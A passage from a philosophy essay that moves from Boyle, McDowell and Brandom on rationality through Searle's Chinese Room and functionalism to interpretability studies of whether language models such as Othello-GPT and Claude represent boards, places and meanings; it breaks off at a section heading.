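The philosopher Matthew Boyle defends a transformative theory of rationality, on which becoming rational changes what it is for us to perceive and to want things. He contrasts this with an additive theory, on which people have the same basic abilities as chimpanzees and can also reason. On the additive theory, a woman and a chimpanzee see the box in the same way, and the woman can also think about what she sees. McDowell's view in *Mind and World* is similar to Boyle's. He says that we share animals' perceptual sensitivity to their surroundings but have it in a special form. Neither philosopher is making a claim about how the eye works.

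Boyle argues in "Additive Theories of Rationality" (2016) that the additive theory has a problem like the one Descartes had in explaining how a mind could affect a body. He asks how, if seeing is an animal ability that works independently of reason, what the woman sees can give her a reason to believe something and not merely cause her to believe it. This is close to McDowell's argument against the Given, and it won't persuade people who think an experience can support a belief without involving concepts. The chimpanzees provide some evidence for their view. A rattle already seems to support a chimpanzee's expectation, so reason may not have to transform perception before perception can support anything.

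Melis and Blakey give another argument against the transformative theory, based on how children become reflective. Suppose your new colleague Sam says he will be at the meeting and isn't, then says he will join you for lunch and doesn't. You notice that both disappointments came from trusting Sam, and you don't rely on his next promise. You have acquired an undermining defeater by generalising from overriding ones. Melis and Blakey argue that a small child can do the same before she can think about her own thoughts, and that she begins to grasp what evidence is by treating Sam's word as bad evidence.

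Melis and Blakey cite an experiment by Melissa Koenig and colleagues in which three- and four-year-olds watched one adult name familiar things correctly while another made mistakes, such as calling a shoe a ball. Many of the children then preferred the reliable adult's name for an object they had never seen before, although children can't usually explain why they believe things until they are five or six. Melis and Blakey concede that the children may only have formed a bad association with the adult who made mistakes. Younger children seem less selective. *Nonverbal Rationality?* found that two-year-olds, dogs and pigs responded unselectively to unreliability. Adults are selective, according to *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*.

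Even if Melis and Blakey are right about how reflection develops, it doesn't follow that reflection involves nothing fundamentally new, as they conclude. A woman learns Dutch with the ears and memory she already had. Dutch used to sound to her like a continuous stream of noise, but now she hears words in it whether she wants to or not. If reason transforms perception, it might do so in the same gradual way. But learning Dutch hasn't changed how she hears rain, and Boyle needs a change that affects everything she perceives.

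The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought McDowell should explain this development, and ended a critique of *Mind and World* by calling on philosophers to show "how our conceptual capacities grow out of our nonconceptual ones". McDowell declined, and Temple (2017) points out in *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge* that Dreyfus never explained it either. Temple thinks the obstacle is their shared assumption that having concepts requires language. He borrows Elisabeth Camp's broader notion of a concept as a representation that its owner can systematically recombine with others. On this view, children could acquire representations first, then concepts, and then the ability to think about their own thinking.

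McDowell has some excuse for declining, because he wanted to know what it is for an experience to give someone a reason, and a history of how we came to have such experiences might not answer that. But he also says that we are born mere animals and become thinkers later, so there must be a time in between. A three-year-old who has stopped believing an adult after hearing them call a shoe a ball doesn't fit well into either category.

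## A program that answers questions in Chinese

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. If someone asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program could answer no, although the story doesn't say so. It used a "script" that the programmers had written about what usually happens in restaurants. Some people concluded that the program understood the story.

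In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) replied with a thought experiment. He imagines himself locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rule book in English. He follows the rules to hand out certain characters when he receives others, identifying them only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the papers they send in a script, a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he has no idea that any of them are about a hamburger. He has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, so Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

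Searle doesn't deny that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines. His target is what he calls strong AI, the view that the right program would make any computer understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the premises of a version he published in 1984:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic. They specify what to do with symbols of certain shapes.
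2. Human minds have contents, or semantics. Their thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax by itself is not sufficient for semantics.

It follows that a program alone isn't sufficient for a mind. The room is meant to support the third premise. David Chalmers parodied the argument by reasoning that recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe can't be enough to make a cake. His point is that a running program is a physical process and not just a text. But the man in the room *is* running the program, so Searle can accept this and ask where in the process the understanding is.

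### The whole room, a robot and a simulated brain

According to the systems reply, the whole room understands Chinese. The man is only one part of it, like the processor in a computer, and the rule book and his notes are other parts. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

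This answer assumes that nothing inside a person can do what the person can't. Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although most of us couldn't solve them ourselves. David Cole adds that if someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the replies won't describe Searle. If anyone understands these questions, it is someone other than Searle, so his failure to understand them is poor evidence that nobody does.

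Cole's point doesn't show that anybody *does* understand them. A novelist can also say what her hero had for breakfast, though the hero doesn't exist. Searle objects that his critics' only reason to believe in this second mind is that the right answers come out. By the same standard, he says, his stomach might understand something, since it too takes things in, processes them and produces a result.

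Supporters of the robot reply concede that a computer shut in a room couldn't know what a hamburger is, so they propose putting it in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle imagines that some of the characters he receives now come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the arms, but to him they are only more characters. Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle that a program alone isn't enough, but objected that a man shuffling paper might be the wrong kind of link between a symbol and a hamburger, and that this wouldn't make every link wrong.

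In the brain simulator reply, the program copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading the story. Searle replaces the nerve cells with water pipes and has the man open and close the valves, following the program. He thinks it is absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He argues that simulating understanding doesn't produce understanding, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

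But some simulations do produce the real thing. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator gives you real answers to your sums. Searle would say, correctly, that the calculator doesn't know what its answers mean either. But the comparison with rain still doesn't show whether simulated understanding is like simulated rain or like simulated calculation.

Zenon Pylyshyn made the difficulty clearer by imagining that chips gradually replace the cells in your brain, each responding exactly as the old cell did. You would go on talking just as you do now. If Searle is right, at some point you would stop meaning anything by what you said, and nobody listening could tell when. This view is consistent, but it implies that meaning has no effect on what anyone says.

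### Defining a belief by what it does

Searle's argument counts against functionalism if it succeeds. The causal role by which functionalists define a mental state covers what brings the state about, how it combines with other states and what behaviour results. A simplified account of a woman's belief that it is raining might look like this:

| What happens | If she is in state A | If she is in state B |
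|---|---|---|
| Drops run down the window | She moves to B | She stays in B |
| People outside fold their umbrellas | She stays in A | She moves to A |
| She goes out while in state K | She leaves her umbrella | She takes her umbrella |
| She goes out while not in state K | She leaves her umbrella | She leaves her umbrella |

On this account, someone believes that it is raining if she has states related in the way the table describes and she is in state B. State K is the wish to keep dry. The table has to define the belief and the wish together, because what the belief makes her do depends on what she wants. The table doesn't mention neurons, so a system of transistors or water pipes could have the same states.

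But the table is far too small. A car's rain sensor goes into one state when there are drops on the glass and another when they are gone, and it starts the wipers if the driver has set the switch to automatic. If we replace "take the umbrella" with "start the wipers", the sensor fits the table and so counts as believing that it is raining. The computer scientist John McCarthy accepted a similar result and wrote that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle thinks any theory with this consequence is false.

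A functionalist can add rows that no rain sensor would fit, such as one for what happens when the woman hears about the neighbour's sprinkler. But it is hard to say when the table is complete. If it has to include everything the belief could lead to, then no two people share a belief, since what it leads to depends on their other beliefs.

Conceptual-role semantics applies the same idea to content. On this view, a symbol in someone's thinking means what it does because of its role in her reasoning, perception and action. For example, if she accepts "P ★ Q" exactly when she accepts both P and Q, it is hard to deny that the star means "and". The view resembles inferentialism, but it usually describes the inferences a thinker is disposed to make, whereas Brandom is concerned with those she *ought* to make.

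The theory is less convincing for words like "elm". The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. The two words played much the same role in his thinking, yet one referred to elms and the other to beeches. Some defenders of the theory therefore count a symbol's connections with things outside the thinker as part of its role. In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, Rapaport (2025) instead counts the relations among a system's own symbols as syntax, even when others call them conceptual-role semantics, and reserves "semantics" for relations between the system and the world.

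If conceptual-role semantics is right, a system whose states have the right roles understands Chinese, even if it consists of a man and a rule book. Schank's program doesn't qualify, because its symbol for a hamburger has a role only in stories about restaurants. The stomach doesn't qualify either, because nothing in it is related to anything else in the way hamburgers are related to menus and hunger. Searle replies that the man could follow rules that gave the symbols any role at all without understanding them. That is true, but functionalists never claimed that whoever carries out a program must understand it.

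### Two reasons for saying that the room doesn't understand

Searle thinks the room doesn't understand Chinese because it lacks the causal powers of a brain. He thinks brains produce understanding through their chemistry, much as plants produce sugar. He says it is an empirical question whether Martians with brains made of something else could also understand. But he tells us nothing about these powers except that they produce understanding, so we couldn't examine a Martian's brain to find out whether it has them.

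Philosophers who talk about the space of reasons can give a different explanation. Suppose someone slips Searle a note in Chinese which says that the waiter saw the man eat the hamburger after all. Searle looks up the characters and hands out others. He is responding to reasons, because he will correct himself if he notices that he has misread a rule. But they are reasons to think that a rule calls for a certain character, not to think anything about a hamburger. If the rule book resembles Schank's program, nothing else in the room can assess whether the waiter is trustworthy.

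This objection doesn't depend on what the room is made of. Having a living brain doesn't make Brandom's parrot understand "red". In Deontologistics' *Computation and its Connotations*, the philosopher Pete Wolfendale treats a trained parrot as a biological version of a program that labels pictures, and points out that neither takes part in giving and asking for reasons. Conversely, if one of Searle's Martians argued with Jim about the tie and dropped its claim for good reasons, we could say that it responded to those reasons without looking inside its head.

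So a machine could in principle overcome this objection by acquiring an ability, whereas Searle thinks no program could give it what it lacks. A text published by Urbanomic states where inferentialists disagree with him. It accepts that syntax by itself doesn't yield meaning, but says that syntax coupled with interaction does.

But philosophers who hold this view need to say what having the ability involves. With a better rule book, the room might answer, "The waiter owes that man money, so I don't believe him." If they reply that these are only characters coming out of a slot, they are relying on Searle's argument after all. Otherwise, they have to explain what more the room would have to do to have the ability.

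### Can language be built out of abilities that don't need it?

In *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), Brandom asks whether the ability to use a language can be broken down into simpler abilities that something without language could have. A child who can multiply and subtract can do long division once she learns which step to take when. Pragmatic AI functionalism is Brandom's name for the view that language could be built up in a similar way. The simpler abilities needn't involve symbols, and could include telling red things from green ones.

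In *A Defence of AI-Functionalism Against Brandom's Arguments from Holism*, Schaefer (2011) explains that Brandom doubts this can be done because of what it takes to keep one's beliefs up to date. If you strike a dry, well-made match, it will light, but not if it is in a strong electromagnetic field. If it is also inside a Faraday cage, which blocks such fields, it will light after all, unless there is no oxygen. Almost any belief might affect an inference, given suitable other beliefs. With only 50 facts that might each be true or false, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations to consider, more than a quadrillion.

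Language makes this worse because speakers can invent new properties without limit. Fodor gave the example of a *fridgeon*, which he defined as follows:

x is a fridgeon at time t if and only if x is a particle at t and Fodor's fridge is on at t.

Fodor defines a fridgeon as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. When he switches it on, the particles in your floor become fridgeons, and you don't check whether the floor will still hold your weight. But Brandom says that for any such property we can describe circumstances, however bizarre, in which an important claim would depend on it. Someone who uses a language must therefore be able to ignore nearly everything she could consider, while still noticing what matters. Working out how a machine could do this is one form of what philosophers call the frame problem.

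Brandom then argues that only a speaker can have this ability, because ignoring a property requires being able to attend to it, and only someone with a language can attend to properties like being a fridgeon. If he is right, an account that built language out of simpler abilities would have to include one that already requires language, so it would explain very little.

Schaefer replies that animals do something similar. A lioness usually does well to pounce on a young animal, but not on an elephant calf with its parents nearby. While stalking a zebra, she doesn't consider whether to spin round three times, although she could learn to if a circus fed her for it. In the same way, most people ignore fridgeons until they take a philosophy course. Brandom can answer that no circus could teach a lioness to pick out fridgeons as such. He is probably right, but it is hard to see why she would need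 to. The difficult part is noticing what matters, such as the calf's parents, and a creature that can't think of fridgeons has no trouble ignoring them.

Brandom's argument also has a gap. Even if only speakers can ignore fridgeons in his sense, this ability might consist of simpler ones that don't need language. Long division, for example, requires knowing arithmetic but still breaks down into steps. Schaefer reports that Brandom says little against this beyond a footnote suggesting that we have no idea how to break ignoring down in this way.

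That was a fairly strong point in 2008, when programmers usually dealt with relevance by limiting in advance what a program could consider. Language models have weakened it. Nobody writes rules telling a model which facts about matches matter. If someone in a story strikes a match in a room described as having no oxygen, a good model will generally take the lack of oxygen into account without first ruling out fridgeons. All the model's internal operations are arithmetic, and none of them requires language.

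Brandom could object that the model learned from text written by people who had already left out what didn't matter. But children also learn from people who do this, and he was asking what the ability consists of, not where it comes from. In the same book he allows that creatures may acquire, through training, abilities that nobody knows how to break down into steps. A trained network makes the contrast between training and following steps less clear, because its training produces a long series of steps that a computer then carries out.

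Wolfendale gives a better reason for caution, which is that he thinks language models learn what a word implies together with what it merely brings to mind. In many sentences "queer" and "strange" imply the same things, but they have different associations, which affect what people say next. A model might connect "oxygen" with "match" because the words often occur together, without distinguishing this from the fact that a match can't burn without oxygen. He suggests that the extra training of reasoning models may help to separate the two. So the success of learned networks doesn't prove Brandom wrong about language, but it removes much of Brandom's reason for thinking that relevance must be especially hard for machines.

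### Language models in the room

Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* claims that language models have refuted Searle's argument. According to the article, Searle's rule book only matches characters with other characters, whereas a model places each word in a space where position reflects meaning. In a version with two dimensions, deadliness and speed, a rattlesnake might be at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). The distance from the rattlesnake to the scorpion is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, and the distance to the tiger is about 7.3. A real model uses thousands of dimensions and learns them from text. The article adds that models that also take in images connect words like "apple" with actual apples.

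But Searle could do this arithmetic too. If we gave him the model's weights and had him multiply the numbers by hand, he still wouldn't know which numbers stood for a tiger. His argument was about every possible program, so a better program can't refute it. The article's conclusion depends on defining understanding as having structures that work like the ones involved in human understanding. That definition may be good, but it is functionalist, and Searle rejects functionalism.

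Language models make the thought experiment harder to trust. A model with 100 billion weights may use each of them about once for every token. At one multiplication a second, Searle would need more than 3,000 years to produce a single token. Paul and Patricia Churchland compared his argument to waving a magnet in a dark room, seeing no light and concluding that light can't be electromagnetic. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is far too low for anyone to see. Slowness doesn't prevent the room from understanding, but picturing a man with a pencil shouldn't make us confident about what thousands of years of arithmetic could or couldn't produce.

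In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from what we observe it doing, such as answering questions, rather than from how it works. Searle would reject this starting point, because he thinks a computer only produces marks that *we* treat as answers. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) use "inflationists" for people who accept at least some claims about the minds of language models, and "deflationists" for those who are more sceptical. Some deflationists say that a model just predicts words. This is the redescription fallacy again, and Rapaport notes that one could equally say that a brain just fires neurons. But he also points out that predicting what people write isn't the same as predicting what is true, since a model trained on text may give "pigs fly" a higher probability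 than "pigs walk".

Asking a model whether it understands doesn't settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that in 2024 ChatGPT answered that it understood English words and then, when someone asked about Searle, answered that it didn't truly understand meaning. Either answer is a likely continuation of the conversation that led to it.

Wolfendale argues that a model's output need not be meaningless. Belshaw's *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"* reports Wolfendale's point that most of us can talk about black holes only because we rely on experts, and that he suggests models may inherit some meaning from human speakers in a similar way. He compares their output to rumours, which nobody in particular need have intended. This seems right about the output, but a rumour that a bank is about to fail can be meaningful and true without understanding anything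 about banks, so the comparison doesn't settle whether a model understands what it produces.

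## A language model trained on the moves of a board game

Searle asks us to judge a program by what a man would understand if he followed it by hand. Researchers can study a language model more directly by recording its activations while it runs and changing them to see what happens. Some of the clearest results come from Othello-GPT, a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello instead of human language. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Emergent World Representations*.

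In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. For example, if a row contains a black disc, then a white disc, then an empty square, Black may play on the empty square, and the white disc turns black.

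The game starts with four discs in the middle, which leaves 60 squares to play on. Li's group gave each of these squares its own token, so the model received each game as a list of up to 60 tokens. The list doesn't include colours or a description of the board. It also doesn't directly show who holds each square, because a disc can change colour many times.

The researchers started with random weights and trained the model to predict the next token in 20 million games, which a program had generated by choosing legal moves at random. They did not give the model the rules. Before training, its top prediction was an illegal move 93% of the time, and afterwards only 0.01% of the time. The model hadn't just memorised games. When the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained the model again, its top prediction was still illegal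 only 0.02% of the time.

### Reading and changing the board

To find out whether the model tracks the board, Li's group used probes. A probe is a small separate program that learns to predict some fact from a network's activations. Each probe received the activations after a given layer and predicted whether a certain square was black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time when given activations from an untrained network, so the probes' own learning can't fully explain the lower error rate.

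These probes were small neural networks. Simpler *linear* probes, which multiply each activation by a fixed number and add up the results, were wrong more than 20% of the time. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reported that linear probes were right up to 99.6% of the time when they classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. This encoding makes sense for a network that predicts both players' moves with the same weights, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours".

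But a probe shows only that the information is there, and the model might make no use of it. Both groups therefore changed the encoded board while the model was running. Nanda and colleagues did this by adding a vector at each layer:

x′ = x + αv

Here x is the model's activations, v is the direction that the probe associates with a label such as "mine" on a particular square, and α sets the strength of the change. Suppose it is Black's turn and the board contains the row described above. If the researchers change the middle disc from "yours" to "mine", Black no longer has anything to trap in that row. A model that uses the encoded board should then stop predicting a move to the empty square, unless another line makes that move legal.

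The researchers counted the moves the model wrongly included or left out, judged against the legal moves on the *altered* board. Li's group found an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. Nanda and colleagues got 0.10 with their simpler method, and 0.02 when they made the model treat an occupied square as empty. Li's group also tried boards that no legal game could produce, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model's training included no similar positions, so it can't have been relying on them.

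The model uses more than its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often settled on the right moves in a layer before the one that completed the board. Many of the empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so a shortcut may be enough. Yet changing the board representation still changed the predictions in late positions, with only 0.112 errors on average.

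Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven other language models, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. After training on all the computer-generated games, each model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates ranged from 2.8% to 6.2%. Models pretrained on ordinary text often did worse than those trained from scratch.

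Yuan and Søgaard also found that they could map one model's activations onto another's, with similarities of 69% to 97%, and they took this as evidence that the models had learned the layout of the board. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it compares the models with each other and not with a board. The models compared had also trained on only 20,000 games each, and they still made illegal predictions in about a quarter to more than a third of the computer-generated positions. The study confirms that many models can learn to make legal moves, but the probes and interventions on Othello-GPT are still the best evidence that the network represents the board internally.

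### Good directions from a bad map

Making legal moves is an easier test than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) describes a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which the players continue until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because a column is rarely full.

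The researchers propose two better tests. The *compression* test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two different sequences that lead to the same situation. The *distinction* test checks whether the model gets the differences in allowed continuations right after two sequences that lead to different situations. The model's precision is the share of its differences that are real, and its recall is the share of the real differences that it captures.

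They ran these tests on models trained to give directions in Manhattan. Each training example consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" and "east". One model learned from shortest routes and another from random ones. They also tested two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on the computer-generated games and the other on championship games between human players.

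| Training data | Top prediction legal | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | nearly 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Random routes | nearly 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| Othello championships | about 95% | 0% | 65% | 27% |
| Random Othello games | 99.99% | 98% | 99% | 100% |

The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time, and a linear probe could usually read the model's current location from its activations. But its routes often became invalid after detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with other legal turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and when they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%. The model trained on random routes still produced valid routes 97% of the time when they replaced half of its turns.

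Even that model had a strange map. When the researchers drew a map to fit its directions, some streets had impossible orientations and others needed flyovers. A map drawn from correct directions, with mistakes added at the model's error rate, looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's errors weren't just occasional slips.

The compression test is strict because the model failed if it allowed even one of 30 sampled continuations after the first route but not after the second. A model could therefore have a mostly accurate map and still score low. The detours are more convincing because they show the model failing at something a driver would need to do.

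Millière and Buckner cite this study, along with research on the network's internal workings, for the claim that Othello-GPT has only a "bag of heuristics", a collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules. But the version trained on random games, which Nanda and colleagues probed, passed these tests almost perfectly. The version that failed had learned from championship games, where strong players avoid many legal moves. It may have given some of those moves a low probability because they were bad, and the distinction test would count that as a failure to capture the board. This doesn't explain its trouble with detours, though. When the researchers replaced a tenth of its moves with random legal ones, it completed only 5% of games without an illegal move.

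### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ask a harder question, which is whether a model draws on what it has learned when it has to learn something new. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which according to Newton is

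F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. A model that had discovered Newton's law should have found this easy, but its predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best matched the model's predictions in five different sets of solar systems. They got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)).

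The comparison may have been somewhat unfair. The researchers also trained a model that recovered Newton's law, but they gave it the masses directly. The transformer received only positions, and a planet's orbit around a much heavier sun barely depends on the planet's mass. That might explain why the transformer got the masses wrong, but not why three of the five formulas leave out distance.

The researchers used a similar test on Othello. They gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a model on a few examples and looked at how it labelled other games. They calculated two scores:

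- *respecting the board* = the probability that two games with the same board get the same label
- *distinguishing boards* = 1 − the probability that two games with different boards get the same label

A transformer that had already learned to play legal moves scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning Othello hadn't helped. The researchers found that the trained models tended to give the same label to different boards that allowed the same next moves.

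This is compatible with the probe results, because a network can contain accurate information that it doesn't use when learning a new task. Someone who finds her way around her neighbourhood every day may be unable to sketch it for a visitor, but we wouldn't conclude that she has no idea where anything is. The planet model is similar to Johannes Kepler, who was certainly thinking about planets when he described their orbits accurately, decades before Newton explained them. So these results are better evidence that the models don't *understand* Othello or orbits than that they don't *represent* discs or planets.

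### Three conditions for representing something

Whether a state in a network represents something depends on whether the state carries information about that thing, whether the system uses that information, and whether the state can be wrong. Probes test the first condition and interventions test the second. Millière and Buckner suggest a way to test the third when a language model gives a singular subject a plural verb. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". A researcher can use a probe to check whether the activations encode the subject as plural. If they do, she can change them to encode it as singular and see whether the model now outputs "is". If it does, that is good evidence that the model made the mistake because it misrepresented the subject.

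But a probe can't show what counts as a mistake, because that depends on what the encoded board is supposed to do. In a network, training can play the part that natural selection plays in teleosemantics. Training kept the weights that led to better predictions. Othello-GPT's encoded board led to better predictions because it matched the position, so it is reasonable to say that matching the position is its function. When the researchers changed a disc in the encoded board, it no longer matched the moves actually played, and as a result the model's next prediction was often illegal in the real game.

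Othello-GPT therefore meets all three conditions as well as most animals do. It is less clear what its board states are *about*. A program generated its training games, so nobody ever put a disc on a board. The list of moves also determines the position, so anything that tracks the position also tracks a fact about the list. We can say that the states are about positions, much as a blindfold chess player's thoughts are about positions even without a board. That is enough for them to be correct or incorrect, but it doesn't show whether a language model can represent things that exist outside text. Manhattan would be a better test, since its streets exist whether or not anyone writes directions, but the model trained on shortest routes represented them badly.

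### Language models and the city of Dallas

Models trained on ordinary text are much harder to study because there is no complete list of the facts they might be tracking. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark showed that linear probes could estimate the latitude and longitude of places from Llama 2's activations as it processed the places' names. This meets the first condition, but the correlation doesn't show that the model uses those activations as a map.

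In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the beginning of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". They found activity associated with Texas inside the model, although the word "Texas" wasn't in the sentence. When they replaced this activity with the activity associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the same kind of evidence as the intervention on Othello-GPT, but from a commercial model trained on text about the real world. The researchers also found a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". They said their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

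Other results suggest that such models mix general procedures with shortcuts. Millière and Buckner report that language models can develop a general mechanism for solving syllogisms, but that other parts of the model can override it if the conclusion conflicts with what the model has learned about the world. They also cite a transformer that learned to follow chains of variables in simple programs. It relied on shortcuts early in training and later developed a procedure that worked for any variable. A model that uses shortcuts may therefore still learn a general procedure with more training.

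Vafa and colleagues applied their 2024 tests to language models using puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the arrangement, but it passed the compression test only 21% of the time. In the other cases, it judged a further clue possible after one set of statements but not after an equivalent set. These results show that a model can answer correctly without having a consistent picture of the situation, but they are weak evidence about current models, which are much stronger.

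Probes also need more care with ordinary text than with Othello. Millière and Buckner describe probes trained to tell whether a model represents a statement as true. When Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested such probes on negations of the same statements, the probes did worse than chance. They may have picked up some feature that true statements in the training set shared, such as sounding like a sentence from Wikipedia.

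### Texas or "Texas"

One could accept Lindsey's experiment and still say that the activity in Claude represents the *word* "Texas" and not the state. The model has only ever received text, in which the word "Texas" connects "Dallas" with "Austin". Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made this objection in 2020 with a thought experiment, which *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* (Gomes and Shyam, 2024) retells. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their replies, although it knows nothing about life above the water. Bender and Koller think the octopus will never learn what the words mean, however good its predictions become.

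Gomes and Shyam answer that the messages aren't random. People have put a vast amount of knowledge into text, and most of what we know comes from earlier knowledge rather than from looking at the thing itself. Nobody alive saw the Battle of Waterloo, but many people know that Napoleon lost it. So we don't need direct contact with *everything* we know about. But someone who reads about Waterloo has already seen fields, horses and people fighting, whereas the octopus has seen nothing that the messages mention.

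Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) defend a different answer, which Millière and Buckner summarise. It builds on the philosopher Saul Kripke's work on names. A man who has heard of Richard Feynman but can only describe him as "a physicist or something" still refers to Feynman when he uses the name, because he got it through a chain of speakers that leads back to Feynman. Even if everything the man believes about Feynman is false, his beliefs are still about Feynman. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words can refer in the same way if the model counts as a member of our linguistic community.

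Kripke also thought that a speaker must intend to use a name for the same person as the people she got it from, and it isn't clear that a model intends anything. Some philosophers say that a model's design can replace this intention, because its developers built it to continue the way people use words. Others, such as Jessica Pepp, drop the requirement and point out that children can pass on a name by merely repeating it. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald raise a harder case, in which a model draws a picture with typed characters and invents names for the picture's parts. Nobody used those names before, so the model can't have inherited what they refer to.

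Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their argument is about words, not the states that produce them. A photocopy of a letter about Texas contains words that refer to Texas, but nothing in the photocopier represents Texas. So their argument may explain how a chatbot's answer can be about Austin, but it doesn't show that anything inside the chatbot represents Austin.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask how a language model's internal states, which are vectors, can be about things in the world and not only about other vectors. They call this the vector grounding problem, because language models work with vectors and not with the symbols of older programs like Schank's. They give two conditions for this. First, the vectors must carry information about the world, which they can do because the people who wrote the training text were responding to the world. Second, the vectors must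 have the *function* of carrying that information. Predicting text doesn't obviously give them this function, since a model can do well at it by keeping track of what people tend to write. But Coelho Mollo and Millière think post-training can, because people reward answers for being true, and this favours states that help produce true answers.

The people who rank a model's answers can only reward what seems true to them. If most of them believe a common myth, training favours states that match the myth. This is like the frog's problem with flies and pellets. We could say that the states have the function of tracking the truth and sometimes fail, or that they have the function of tracking what people will approve of and do it well. Mollo and Millière's view is plausible when people can check an answer, as they can with the capital of Texas, but when they can't, it is hard to see why the first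 description would be better than the second. A model with a camera may still have this problem, because on Mollo and Millière's view what matters is what training selects its states for, and text alone can be enough.

### Whose view of the board is it?

A conceptualist can accept the results of all these experiments and still consider them irrelevant, because the encoded board is a state of a mechanism and nobody has a view of the board. McDowell similarly insisted that the frog's eye talks to its brain and not to the frog. He holds that the mechanism has content only in an "as if" sense.

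If this were a reason to ignore the evidence from Othello-GPT, it would also be a reason to ignore much of what we know about brains, because neuroscientists use the same methods. They record from nerve cells to see what information the cells carry, and they interfere with the system to see how behaviour changes. When Sperry rotated the frogs' eyes, their strikes went wrong in the way one would expect if a map in the brain guided them. The evidence that Othello-GPT uses an encoded board is at least as direct. Anyone who says that the frog's map misrepresents the lure's position should accept that the model's board can misrepresent a disc.

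McDowell could consistently treat both cases as "as if", since he thinks that facts about a brain only explain what *enables* an animal to be in touch with its surroundings. He would then say that the cases differ because the frog's case involves an animal as well as an internal map. The frog needs to eat, and it becomes informed about a bug-like object in front of it. Othello-GPT has no needs, and it isn't trying to win, because its training games consisted of random moves. Millière and Buckner add that there is no evidence that it plays out future moves to find a way to win. So the board represented inside the model seems to inform nothing except other parts of the mechanism.

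This is a good reason to deny that Othello-GPT *sees* or *knows* where the discs are, but it has nothing to do with concepts or reasons. By McDowell's own account, frogs have neither, yet they are in touch with flies. Unlike a frog, Othello-GPT has no life in which getting the board wrong would matter to it. Someone who thinks that only a subject can represent anything could deny on this ground that the model represents the board, but she couldn't also say that the reason is its lack of conceptual capacities.

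The lack of reasons matters to whether the model understands Othello. Its encoded board changes after every move, but only in the way a rain sensor changes when more drops land on the glass. If a human following a game learned that the player writing it down had made a mistake ten moves ago, they would work out the position again. Nobody can tell Othello-GPT about the mistake, because its vocabulary consists of 60 squares and cannot be used to express that an earlier move was wrong.

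## Machines with sensory input

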